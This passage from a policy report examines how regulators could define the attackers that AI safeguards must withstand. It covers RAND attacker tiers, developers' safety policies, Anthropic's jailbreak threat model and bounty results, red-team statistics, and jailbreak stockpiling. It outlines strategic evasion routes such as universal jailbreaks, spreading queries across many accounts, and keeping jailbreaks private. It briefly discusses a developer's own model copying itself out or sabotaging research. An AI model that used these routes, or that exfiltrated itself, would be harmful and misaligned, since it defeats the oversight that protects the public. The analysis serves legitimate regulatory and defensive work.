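AI would help attackers more on some routes than on others. It could make an amateur much better at finding flaws or writing convincing messages, but it can't easily supply bribes, a burglary team or a job inside the company. An amateur with AI might therefore have OC3's technical skill and OC1's budget. RAND's single scale works well when skill, money and access rise together, and AI weakens that link. A licence could specify the attacker's digital skill separately from money and physical means, just as the nuclear rule lists weapons, vehicles and inside help one by one.

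### AI agents as the intruders

An attack may also involve almost no people. Suppose someone runs 50 copies of an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, for 20 hours at $10 an hour each. This buys 1,000 hours of work for $10,000. The budget is at the limit for OC2, while the time is shorter than the several days allowed for OC1. The head count lies between OC3 and OC4 if each agent counts as a person, but it is OC1 or OC2 if only the human operator counts.

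The attacker could also be the developer's own model. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider threat. RAND assumes that an OC3 insider has good access but much less expertise than a professional hacking team. A capable model working inside the company might have both the access and the expertise. Much of the vetting in the draft standard would be useless against a model, because it has no references to check and can't be deterred by prison.

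The defences against foreign states would still help, and Thiergart and colleagues expect them to overlap substantially with the defences against such a model. For example, an isolated network and a limit on outgoing data work against both a model and a spy. However, the group's first draft contains no measures specific to such a model, so a company that followed it could not yet claim to have addressed this threat fully.

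### Updating the tiers

RAND's wording partly answers both problems. An operation counts as OC3 if it is "comparable to" the work of ten experienced professionals, so a group of AI agents that achieves as much would count even if one person controls it. A regulator would still need tests that compare agents with human teams.

A licence would also have to specify which AI tools the human teams are assumed to have. If the ten professionals use the AI tools of 2024, the tier stays fixed, but more and more real attackers will exceed it. Assuming they use whatever tools are available at the time of the attack keeps the tier realistic, but makes it stronger every year. RAND's definitions do not specify which tools to assume, so a licence that copied them would leave the question open to dispute after a theft.

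Another answer is to reassess periodically what each tier can do. RAND describes its scores as estimates of current feasibility and expects the measures at each level to need correction. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension two years later, they reprinted the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged but asked experts for new scores suited to the theft of knowledge. A regulator could collect new scores for weight theft every year, keeping the head counts and budgets fixed and asking what those resources can now achieve. ENISA plans similar revisions to its smart-card tables.

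New scores are much quicker to produce than new defences, though. A company can replace a vulnerable program within days, but secure buildings and the security features of AI chips take years. A regulator that raised the requirements every year could leave a licensee with no way to comply in time.

That is a reason to favour measures that depend less on how skilled the attacker is. Fixing software flaws protects the weights only while the company repairs them at least as fast as attackers find new ones. A hardware limit on outgoing data would still slow down a thief who had become ten times better at finding flaws, provided the thief couldn't get around the hardware.

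## The attackers named in developers' safety policies

RAND gives each of its attacker tiers a head count, a time limit and a budget, but most AI companies describe the people they defend against in a few words. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected what twelve developers had written about attackers in their frontier safety policies as of 21 April 2026. In these policies, companies explain which dangerous model abilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a release. The table gives the main wording from most of the twelve policies.

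| Company and date of policy | Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level understanding |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; for new kinds of weapon, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
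| G42, February 2025 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million in computing power |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; "well-resourced" groups of high skill | None, but a comparison with expert teams working for a month or more |
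| Microsoft, February 2025 | A "medium-skilled actor" with a technical education; an expert with a PhD | A "low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "Professional hackers" |
| Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, 2024–2025 | None | None |

Google DeepMind's entry shows the wording before its April 2026 update.

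Four of these companies use the term "well-resourced" without defining it. On RAND's scale, it could describe a crime syndicate with $1 million or a state operation with $1 billion. Magic's description is much more useful to a tester, who could recruit a few talented undergraduates and give them three months and $1 million for computing. Magic doesn't specify how many queries the student may send or whether anyone helps. Because it published the dollar figure, though, critics can check the description against the IAEA's test that an attacker's attributes should be a credible combination. It may fail that test, since few undergraduates can spend $1 million on computing.

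Most of these descriptions refer to the person a model might help, who may not be the person who gets past its safeguards. Novices can use jailbreaks that experts publish, so a safeguard has to withstand experts even if the company's policy mentions only novices.

The weapons scenarios in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* include small cells with little skill, but its safeguard tests assume competent, motivated attackers whose access varies. For a hosted model, they can use the best jailbreaks known. If Meta releases the weights or offers fine-tuning, they can also retrain the model. Meta sets no limit on the attackers' hours, money or queries, so a regulator could not tell from a passed test how much effort the safeguards can withstand.

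### Anthropic's attacker in detail

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows that a company can describe the attacker in detail. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote the report under an earlier version of its policy, but the April 2026 version describes a similar novice attacker.

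The standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. The company took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals get such weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could yet base one on solid real-world statistics.

After consulting outside experts, Anthropic assumed that the attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and wants the kind of weapon the company's classifiers were built to block. It then considered seven ways the attacker could get those answers.

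| Route | Why Anthropic thought its safeguards were sufficient |
|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and the company can often fix them within ten days |
| Find a new universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before red teams, paid bug hunters and people who post jailbreaks online |
| Get a secret jailbreak from someone else | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
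| Abuse a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | The company vets and monitors these customers and watches for leaked credentials |
| Steal the weights | Its security controls would make theft very difficult for most attackers |
| Use a stolen copy that someone else has shared | The theft is difficult, and the company would probably notice a widely shared copy |
| Ask questions that look harmless | The classifiers are also designed to block this |

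Anthropic considered public jailbreaks the most important route, because at the time anyone could easily find one for most AI models. It expected a highly effective jailbreak for its own protected models to be public on at most 10–20% of days, or 6 to 12 days of a 60-day weapons project.

Whether fixing jailbreaks quickly is enough depends on how the attacker works. It would disrupt someone who has to try each step before knowing what to ask next. But someone who could get a complete plan in one session would only need the jailbreak to last that long, and dozens of queries can fit into an afternoon.

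Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but was unsure how likely it was. It provisionally left such short interactions out of its main analysis and accepted weaker protection in two situations. In the first, a small amount of guidance is enough. The classifiers are still meant to block it, but the company can be less sure of preventing harm. In the second, an attacker takes an approach to these weapons that Anthropic did not concentrate on. The company judged both situations less likely than the threats it had planned for, and did not think its standard required strong assurance against them.

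One of Anthropic's experiments tested how well novices could do with an expert's jailbreak. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, to spend up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a virus. A third of them had only internet search, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much less useful.

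The result is weak evidence about the attacker in the rest of the report. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Participants also had only 16 hours, while the assumed attacker has weeks or months. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce the quality of answers as much as this one did.

### Six attributes and a complete profile

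Zhang proposes that companies describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. A company would have to fill in all six, so readers could immediately see if one was missing. The last column below is based on one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts for existing services | Achieves what the field thought impossible | Uses ordinary chat services |
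| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Graduate training in microbiology |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny group doing everything | An institution of 100 or more | Works alone |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Shares a university laboratory |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | One to six months |

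Treating infrastructure separately from money distinguishes what attackers can already use from what they could still buy. This avoids a problem with RAND's budgets, which leave out the tools an attacker already owns.

Zhang based the money tiers partly on what real attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The time tiers have a weaker basis because they combine how long terrorists planned physical attacks with how long hackers went undetected inside a network, which Zhang acknowledges are different stages of an attack.

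The tiers are also hard to apply consistently. Zhang codes the researcher as someone who runs their own copy of a model, but describes a person with little experience beyond basic consumer services. That description fits the lowest tier, which is the one the table uses. The difference matters because someone who can run an open-weight model avoids all the monitoring on a hosted one. In Zhang's other example, a criminal group has "intermediate" skill with AI but gets the code for "advanced". Auditors will probably disagree about the codes too, since Zhang created the taxonomy and still has this difficulty.

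None of the six attributes limits the number of queries or specifies whether the attacker has the weights. A licence for a hosted model would need to add at least these two entries. Zhang wrote mainly for open-weight developers, who can't limit queries or access to the weights.

### What a profile changes in a test

The researcher's profile affects who should take part in a test and what they should do. A basic biology quiz would be of little use, because the researcher already knows the subject. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting people with PhDs instead of second-year undergraduates. Participants should work alone, over several sessions, with equipment typical of a shared laboratory. They should use ordinary prompts, because the researcher doesn't know how to fine-tune a model.

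A profile also helps determine how many attempts a model should get at each task. *Pass@5* is the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and *pass@100* is the chance of at least one in a hundred. Zhang asks which better represents the time and money an attacker has, and the choice can reverse a test's result.

Meta gives its models ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If a model's chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts (its pass@10) is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and does not run harder tests. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would have a pass@10 of 40 per cent, so Meta would not test it further, even though its chance of success within 100 attempts would be over 99 per cent.

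The right number of attempts depends on how the attacker checks whether one has worked. A hacker can often run a program and see within seconds. If each attempt cost $5, a hundred would cost $500, which even an attacker in the lowest money tier could afford. A biologist may have to test each answer in a laboratory. If that took a week, the researcher in the example could make 4 attempts in one month or 26 in six. Giving the model a hundred attempts would therefore overstate the threat from the researcher, while giving it five would badly understate the threat from the hacker.

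### The attacker in FUSE

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous abilities across models, gives a second explicit definition. (This is a different Zhang.) Its attacker has general scientific knowledge but no laboratory and no expertise in the dangerous subject. They can send repeated queries to a commercial model, hold long conversations with it and add misleading context. The definition excludes attackers who tamper with a model's training, compromise its tools or run it as an autonomous agent for long periods.

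The researchers tested twelve commercial models on 298 chemical and biological scenarios. In each scenario, an automated red team had five turns to draw out harmful information and chose its next step based on the model's last reply. A trial version for cyber attacks used a fixed sequence of three turns.

In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro briefly refused the first request, but by the fifth turn it had provided a full set of hazardous instructions. A test that stopped after one turn would have recorded a refusal. But five turns is also a low limit for an attacker who can send repeated queries, and the definition sets no limit on how often an attacker may start again, or on money or calendar time.

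The attacker in the tests is also more capable than the one in the definition. Experts prepared many of the prompts, and the automated red team could escalate a conversation. Jin and colleagues therefore describe their tests as representing a non-expert helped by red-team templates. That is a sensible attacker to test against, but a regulator who read only the list of attributes would underestimate the attacker's skill.

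A regulator could not yet use the scores to decide whether a model is safe enough, because another AI model graded the conversations and rated the models' defences about 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did. The grader ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, so the scores are more useful for comparing models.

### Companies choose their own attacker

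A company that defines the attacker its safeguards must withstand can choose one it already knows how to stop. The ASL-3 report shows how much freedom a company has to interpret its own standard. Anthropic acknowledged that others could reasonably read the standard as requiring stronger assurance or protection against less likely attacks. It rejected those readings as disproportionately burdensome and concluded that it had met the standard under its own reading.

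This doesn't prove that Anthropic picked an easy target. Public jailbreaks worked on most models at the time and required almost no skill, so an independent regulator might well have started there too. The company also said where its protection was lower, which gave critics something specific to dispute. But a licensing authority that sees only the attacker the company selected can't tell whether the choice was sound or merely convenient.

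Zhang suggests that companies record their attacker profiles before running tests, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. Outside auditors would check the profiles in each company's policy, and then whether the tests for each new model matched them. This would stop a company from switching to a weaker attacker after a bad result. But a company has a good idea of how strong its safeguards are before any formal test, and could register a weak attacker from the start. A regulator would therefore need to set the profile, or at least be able to reject it.

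### Labels that nobody can audit

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 per cent. Five companies scored zero on explaining how they matched their methods for drawing out a model's abilities to real attackers' methods. The researchers concluded that the policies might help companies improve their own work but gave outsiders little basis for checking it. They judged only the written policies, so some companies may do better in practice.

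They also found that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. Meta has since published one as an illustration. On a set of biological requests, its system must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent under a "typical" set of attacks. Anyone with the results could check these percentages, but a model could meet the second threshold even if the attacks drew unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the requests. The word "typical" does not specify the attacker's skill or persistence. Meta promises to list and justify the attacks it used in a report on each model, which would help a regulator work out what kind of attacker they represent.

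Companies have a legal reason to stay vague about attackers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A violation would be easier to prove if the company had committed to stopping an undergraduate with three months than if it had committed to stopping a "low-skilled actor".

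### Open-weight developers

Developers that publish their weights have the most reason to define an attacker in advance, because they can't correct a mistake after release. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not described one. MiniMax and Mistral were among six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not published one when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

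Developers that release open-weight models can still specify the attacker they plan for. Meta's policy covers open releases and assumes a stronger attacker for them, one who can retrain the model. A licensing authority could ask any open-weight developer to describe its assumed attacker in at least that much detail before release, when the answer can still affect the decision.

### Flexibility and secrecy

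The best argument for loose definitions is that nobody yet knows which attackers matter most, so a company that fixed every detail in 2024 might have spent the next two years defending against the wrong one. Meta says its approach keeps the attacker realistic because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of techniques. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but warn that it makes companies' decisions hard to predict. They also note that some companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

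Companies can fix the attacker's resources in a policy without restricting the methods. For example, a policy could specify one expert, 200 hours and 5,000 queries through the public interface, and let the red team use any technique it knew, including one published the day before. The company could revise these limits each year and explain why.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of which weapons a classifier covers would show attackers which ones it misses, and a detailed scenario could serve as a plan for an attack. Anthropic published only a summary of its threat models, and Meta withholds the individual steps in its scenarios.

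These reasons apply much less to the attacker's general profile. An attacker learns little from reading that a company defends against a lone graduate with $1,000 and six months, although an exact query limit might show how long to keep trying. Anthropic disclosed that its protection was lower against people who need only a little guidance, which is probably more useful to an attacker than a budget or a team size. A regulator could therefore follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach and publish the broad tiers while keeping the exact limits and scenarios confidential.

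## Effort and query limits for attacks on hosted models

An attack on a hosted model has to pass through the developer's servers, so a regulator can set limits on the assumed attacker's hours of work, queries and accounts, and check queries and bans against the developer's records.

Attackers can use up a query budget quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testers in an Anthropic bounty programme spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break one system, or 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, 1,000 queries would last about nine hours. If a licence assumed an attacker with 200 hours and 1,000 queries, that attacker would run out of queries long before running out of time, unless they spent most of the hours preparing.

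When a company bans accounts for suspicious requests, an attacker has to buy new ones to continue. Suppose an attack takes 3,400 queries, which is 30 hours at the testers' pace, and the company bans an account after 20 suspicious requests. If every request looked suspicious, the attacker would need 170 accounts. An attacker with $30,000 could afford them if each cost $176 or less. If identity checks raised the price to $500, the money would run out after 60 accounts and 1,200 queries. Because the number of queries an attacker can send depends partly on the company's defences, a regulator could specify the attacker's money and let testers find out how many queries it buys.

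### A safety case based on delay

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could use such measurements to argue that its AI model is safe enough to offer. The developer would concede that the model is dangerous without safeguards, then try to show that the safeguards take up so much of attackers' time that the remaining risk is below a set threshold. The AI Security Institute, one of the organisations behind the work, summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and presents it as a way to base release decisions on measured thresholds.

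The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the dangerous field. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must argue separately that its model adds no significant risk in other ways, for example by helping experts. Clymer and colleagues leave that judgment to specialists who have seen the results of capability tests. A regulator would need to examine the judgment closely, because the rest of the argument covers only novices.

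Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to ask. They keep it from the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise prepare for those requests alone. A red team then tries to get the answers. To make its results a cautious estimate of what novices can do, the developer has to give the testers at least the same means:

- **Skill:** it hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and adds members of the public through a bounty programme.
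- **Resources:** testers can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and can buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could.
- **Knowledge:** they know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and learn the score of each answer they submit.
- **Freedom:** they can reword requests and start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs the answers in a particular order.
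- **Motive:** contractors earn a bonus for getting through and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain from the model's release.

The developer can make the test more or less demanding for the safeguards by changing what testers know. If the developer gives them the correct answers in advance, they can see at once when the model is wrong and try again. If it hides the answers and penalises wrong submissions, the test is closer to a novice's situation but less cautious. A regulator comparing two companies would need to know which version each had used.

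For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. An answer counts as 1 if it is as helpful as the unguarded model's, 0 if it is useless, and a fraction if it falls in between. The curve's shape shows how the safeguards slow the tester. If a tester spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then gets every answer, the curve stays flat for 30 hours and then rises almost vertically. If each request needs a new jailbreak, the curve climbs slowly. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them to cover longer attacks.

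Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately, because frequent bans would interrupt the main test. When a tester does something that would trigger a ban, the developer tells them and adds time to their total. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

The treatment of safeguard updates is less convincing. In the example, the company updates its safeguards every 24 hours. During tests, it also updates them after every three fulfilled requests, because experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. But a novice who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could request a month's worth of help before the next update and save the answers for later. Anthropic also left this possibility out of its main analysis in 2025.

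### From delay to expected harm

The uplift model is a calculation that converts this delay into expected harm. It needs the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), the share of attempts that last each length of time (*f*(*t*)), and the chance of success after that time (*p*(*t*)). The expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across short and long attempts. The uplift is the harm expected with the safeguarded AI model minus the harm expected with no AI model at all. (In the paper's formula for harm with no AI model, the success curve is the one for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake. Read literally, it would make almost any safeguard appear to reduce risk below its original level.)

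Safeguards enter the calculation by shifting the success curve:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here *Q* is the number of requests a novice makes each day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days. A novice who persists reaches the same chance of success as with an unguarded model, but *E*(*r*) days later, and some novices will have given up by then.

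An example with invented numbers shows how much the shape of the delay matters. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, half lasting 60 days and half 90, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. With an unguarded model, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success after 40 days, 5 per cent after 60 and 10 per cent after 90.

| Situation | Success in 60 days | Success in 90 days | Expected harm a year | Uplift |
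|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 2% | $150 million | None |
| Unguarded model | 5% | 10% | $750 million | $600 million |
| Safeguards add a day for every two days of work | 2% | 5% | $350 million | $200 million |
| One universal jailbreak, found in 30 hours | 4.4% | 9.3% | About $690 million | About $540 million |

The steady delay removes two-thirds of the uplift. The attacker needs thirty hours of expert effort, or nearly four working days, to develop the universal jailbreak, but does this only once. This one-time delay is a small part of a project that lasts two or three months, and it removes only a tenth of the uplift. A company can make the delay recur if it keeps finding and fixing jailbreaks, so the safety case depends heavily on what happens after release.

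The formula gives misleading results when safeguards are very strong. It assumes that novices keep using the AI model however long the safeguards delay them. With long enough delays, someone using the model would do worse than someone without it, and the calculated uplift would be negative. A real attacker would stop using the model, so a regulator should not let a company use a negative result to offset other risks.

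Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Testers can measure the delay, but experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage from each. Halving the assumed number of attempts halves the estimated risk, even if the safeguards stay the same. If a licence used this method, the regulator should set both estimates for every applicant and leave companies to provide evidence about the delay.

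### The warning signal after release

The hypothetical developer keeps the red team working after the model is deployed. Testers can spend months on an attack, and they watch social media and black markets for jailbreaks that novices could obtain. The developer uses their results in the uplift model to estimate risk continuously. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

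To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. Risk doesn't jump at once, because novices still need time to complete their projects. In the simulation, it takes three months to cross the threshold. If the developer needs one month to respond, it has

3 months − 1 month = 2 months

to notice the problem. If a group used the jailbreak privately and the company found out after ten weeks, the repair would come more than a week too late.

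This margin depends on the kind of harm. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also assume that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A widely publicised one could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

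### Anthropic's bounty programmes

The largest published tests of this kind concern Anthropic's classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimate that the 183 people they counted as active spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report and paid $95,000 in total.

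An answer counted if another AI model judged that it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions. Whether the safeguards held therefore depends on how many questions a real attacker needs answered and in how much detail, and a licence would have to specify both.

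One report seemed to answer every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how Anthropic had set up the service, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, so they did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but a licensing authority should count the report because a real attacker could have exploited the error just as easily.

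The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version, which guarded against chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. A company can also change how strict its classifiers are. Anthropic, for instance, gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those on its other models. A red-team result should therefore apply only to the settings the testers attacked.

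Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems on eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
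| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The final system refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, so Anthropic did not achieve this result by blocking large numbers of harmless requests. The system is probably stronger than the older design, but testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is too few to measure the improvement well. If the system had been no better, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

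The number of vulnerabilities per query can also be misleading, because testers who send thousands of careless requests lower it without making the safeguard any stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report that the single vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. But the quickest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

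The discovery times from Anthropic's testers do not form a single trend with the British results, in which an expert's time to break a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The British figures come from specialists at the AI Security Institute, while Anthropic's testers ranged from experienced professionals to newcomers and reported their own times. A requirement that safeguards withstand "30 hours" of attack would be much harder to meet against the institute's specialists than against an average bounty hunter.

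An attacker may also need more time to find a jailbreak that gives good answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one and 49 per cent under the other. The first jailbreak a novice finds may therefore be of little use, because a novice can't spot the mistakes. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that does less damage to the answers.

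### What a failed red team proves

Suppose *n* testers work independently, each with the same chance *p* of breaking a model. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 100 attackers all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that a similar attacker succeeds is about 3 per cent, so the test doesn't rule out 30 successes among 1,000 such attackers. For the 183 active testers in Anthropic's 2025 programme, the bound is 1.6 per cent, or about 2.6 per cent if a report that relied on a set-up error is counted as a success.

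These bounds are much too high to support a finding that nobody will get through. In the earlier comparison with nuclear plants, each of 1,000 attackers could have only about a one in 20,000 chance of success. To show that from failed attacks alone, a company would need about 60,000 testers, all of whom failed. A regulator would also need other evidence, such as how quickly the company detects attacks and repairs its safeguards.

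The bound also applies only to attackers who make an effort similar to the testers'. The 183 testers averaged 26 hours, but Sharma and colleagues counted someone as active after 15 queries and three blocked requests. If only 50 of them made a serious attempt, the bound for serious attackers would be 6 per cent.

Counting hours instead of people partly solves this problem. The final 2026 system withstood 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. By the same rule, that result is consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. The crime syndicate RAND describes has ten professionals and several months. In three months they could work about 4,800 hours and, at that highest rate, expect to find eight. This estimate assumes that every hour is equally productive, but a specialist's five-hundredth hour is probably more productive than a newcomer's first.

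### Better attackers, shared results and many accounts

The 3/*n* rule does not hold if real attackers are more skilled than the testers, as with Anthropic's two-stage system. Bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with "substantial effort and automated tools". No number of additional failures by the bounty hunters would have shown that those experts would fail. A licence would also have to state how many hours and queries count as "substantial".

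The testers had some advantages over real attackers. Anthropic explained how the 2025 system worked and told participants which of their answers had met the standard, which a novice could not easily judge. But Anthropic paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so testers had less reason to look for a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger rewards might have produced a stronger attack. The bound could therefore be too high for an isolated novice and too low for a determined specialist.

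Automation weakens any limit on hours. A program sending one query a second could make 198,000 attempts, the number in the final 2026 test, in just over two days. The human testers took 1,736 hours, or about 43 working weeks for one person. The program's attempts might be worse than a person's, and a company would probably notice 86,400 requests a day from one account. But if the attacker spread them over 1,000 accounts, each would send about 86 a day. Limits on queries and accounts are therefore more useful against automated attacks than limits on time.

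A test with a fixed set of attacks can't show how well safeguards resist automated attackers. In the automated test of Anthropic's improved 2025 classifiers, attacks prepared in advance succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and less than 5 per cent of the time with the classifiers in place. An adaptive program would change its next attempt after each refusal, and could discard methods that failed and concentrate on the few that worked.

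Attackers are not independent if they share what they find. Suppose each of 1,000 attackers has a one in 500 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, which is well below the bound from 183 failures. If they kept their results to themselves, about two would succeed. If anyone who succeeded published the method, all 1,000 would have an 86 per cent chance of being able to use it until the company fixed the problem.

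Attackers with many accounts can also distort the company's statistics. If one person loses 49 accounts and gets past the safeguards with the fiftieth, the company's logs might show one success among 50 users, or 2 per cent, even though the only attacker succeeded. A company that uses its records to support a licence application should therefore try to link accounts controlled by the same person, and treat its count of failed attacks with caution where it can't.

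### Jailbreaks that attackers keep back

Tests and monitoring can reveal only the attacks that people choose to use. According to the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, skilled attackers may have good reason to wait. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the company to find and fix, and the same jailbreak may enable more harm on a later model. Some capable attackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models are too weak for their purposes.

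The essay illustrates the choice with a simple calculation. A jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so the chance that it still works halves every *h* months. The value of using it rises by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes *τ* months. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting *Δ* months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first part falls with time and the second rises. The best delay is *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or about 1.44*h* − *τ*. If the result is negative, the attacker should act immediately.

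The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, a figure from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Waiting then raises the jailbreak's expected value whenever its half-life exceeds about three months. With a half-life of one year, the attacker should wait 13 months. The jailbreak would then have only a 47 per cent chance of still working, but it would be worth four times as much if it did, so its expected value would nearly double.

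The conclusion depends on the half-life of jailbreaks, which nobody has measured. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for secret software flaws, but a company can retrain its classifiers much more often than most software makers redesign their products. Anthropic has said it can often fix a public jailbreak within ten days, which would make waiting pointless once a method was known. A secret jailbreak lasts until somebody else finds it or a new safeguard happens to block it.

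The calculation also assumes that the attacker makes a single decision about when to act, but someone might instead use a jailbreak a few times a month and hope to avoid notice. A criminal who needs money now, or who fears that a rival will find the same method, has less reason to wait. Novices who depend on published methods have no secret jailbreaks to save. The essay says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

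Even so, the possibility that a group is storing a jailbreak weakens the monitoring in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Their hypothetical developer looks for jailbreaks online and buys them on black markets, so it would miss one that was kept private. If the group released it when a more capable model came out, the record of failed attacks on the earlier model would have given the developer no warning. A regulator should therefore ask for new tests of each more capable model, even if its safeguards are unchanged and nobody is known to have broken them.

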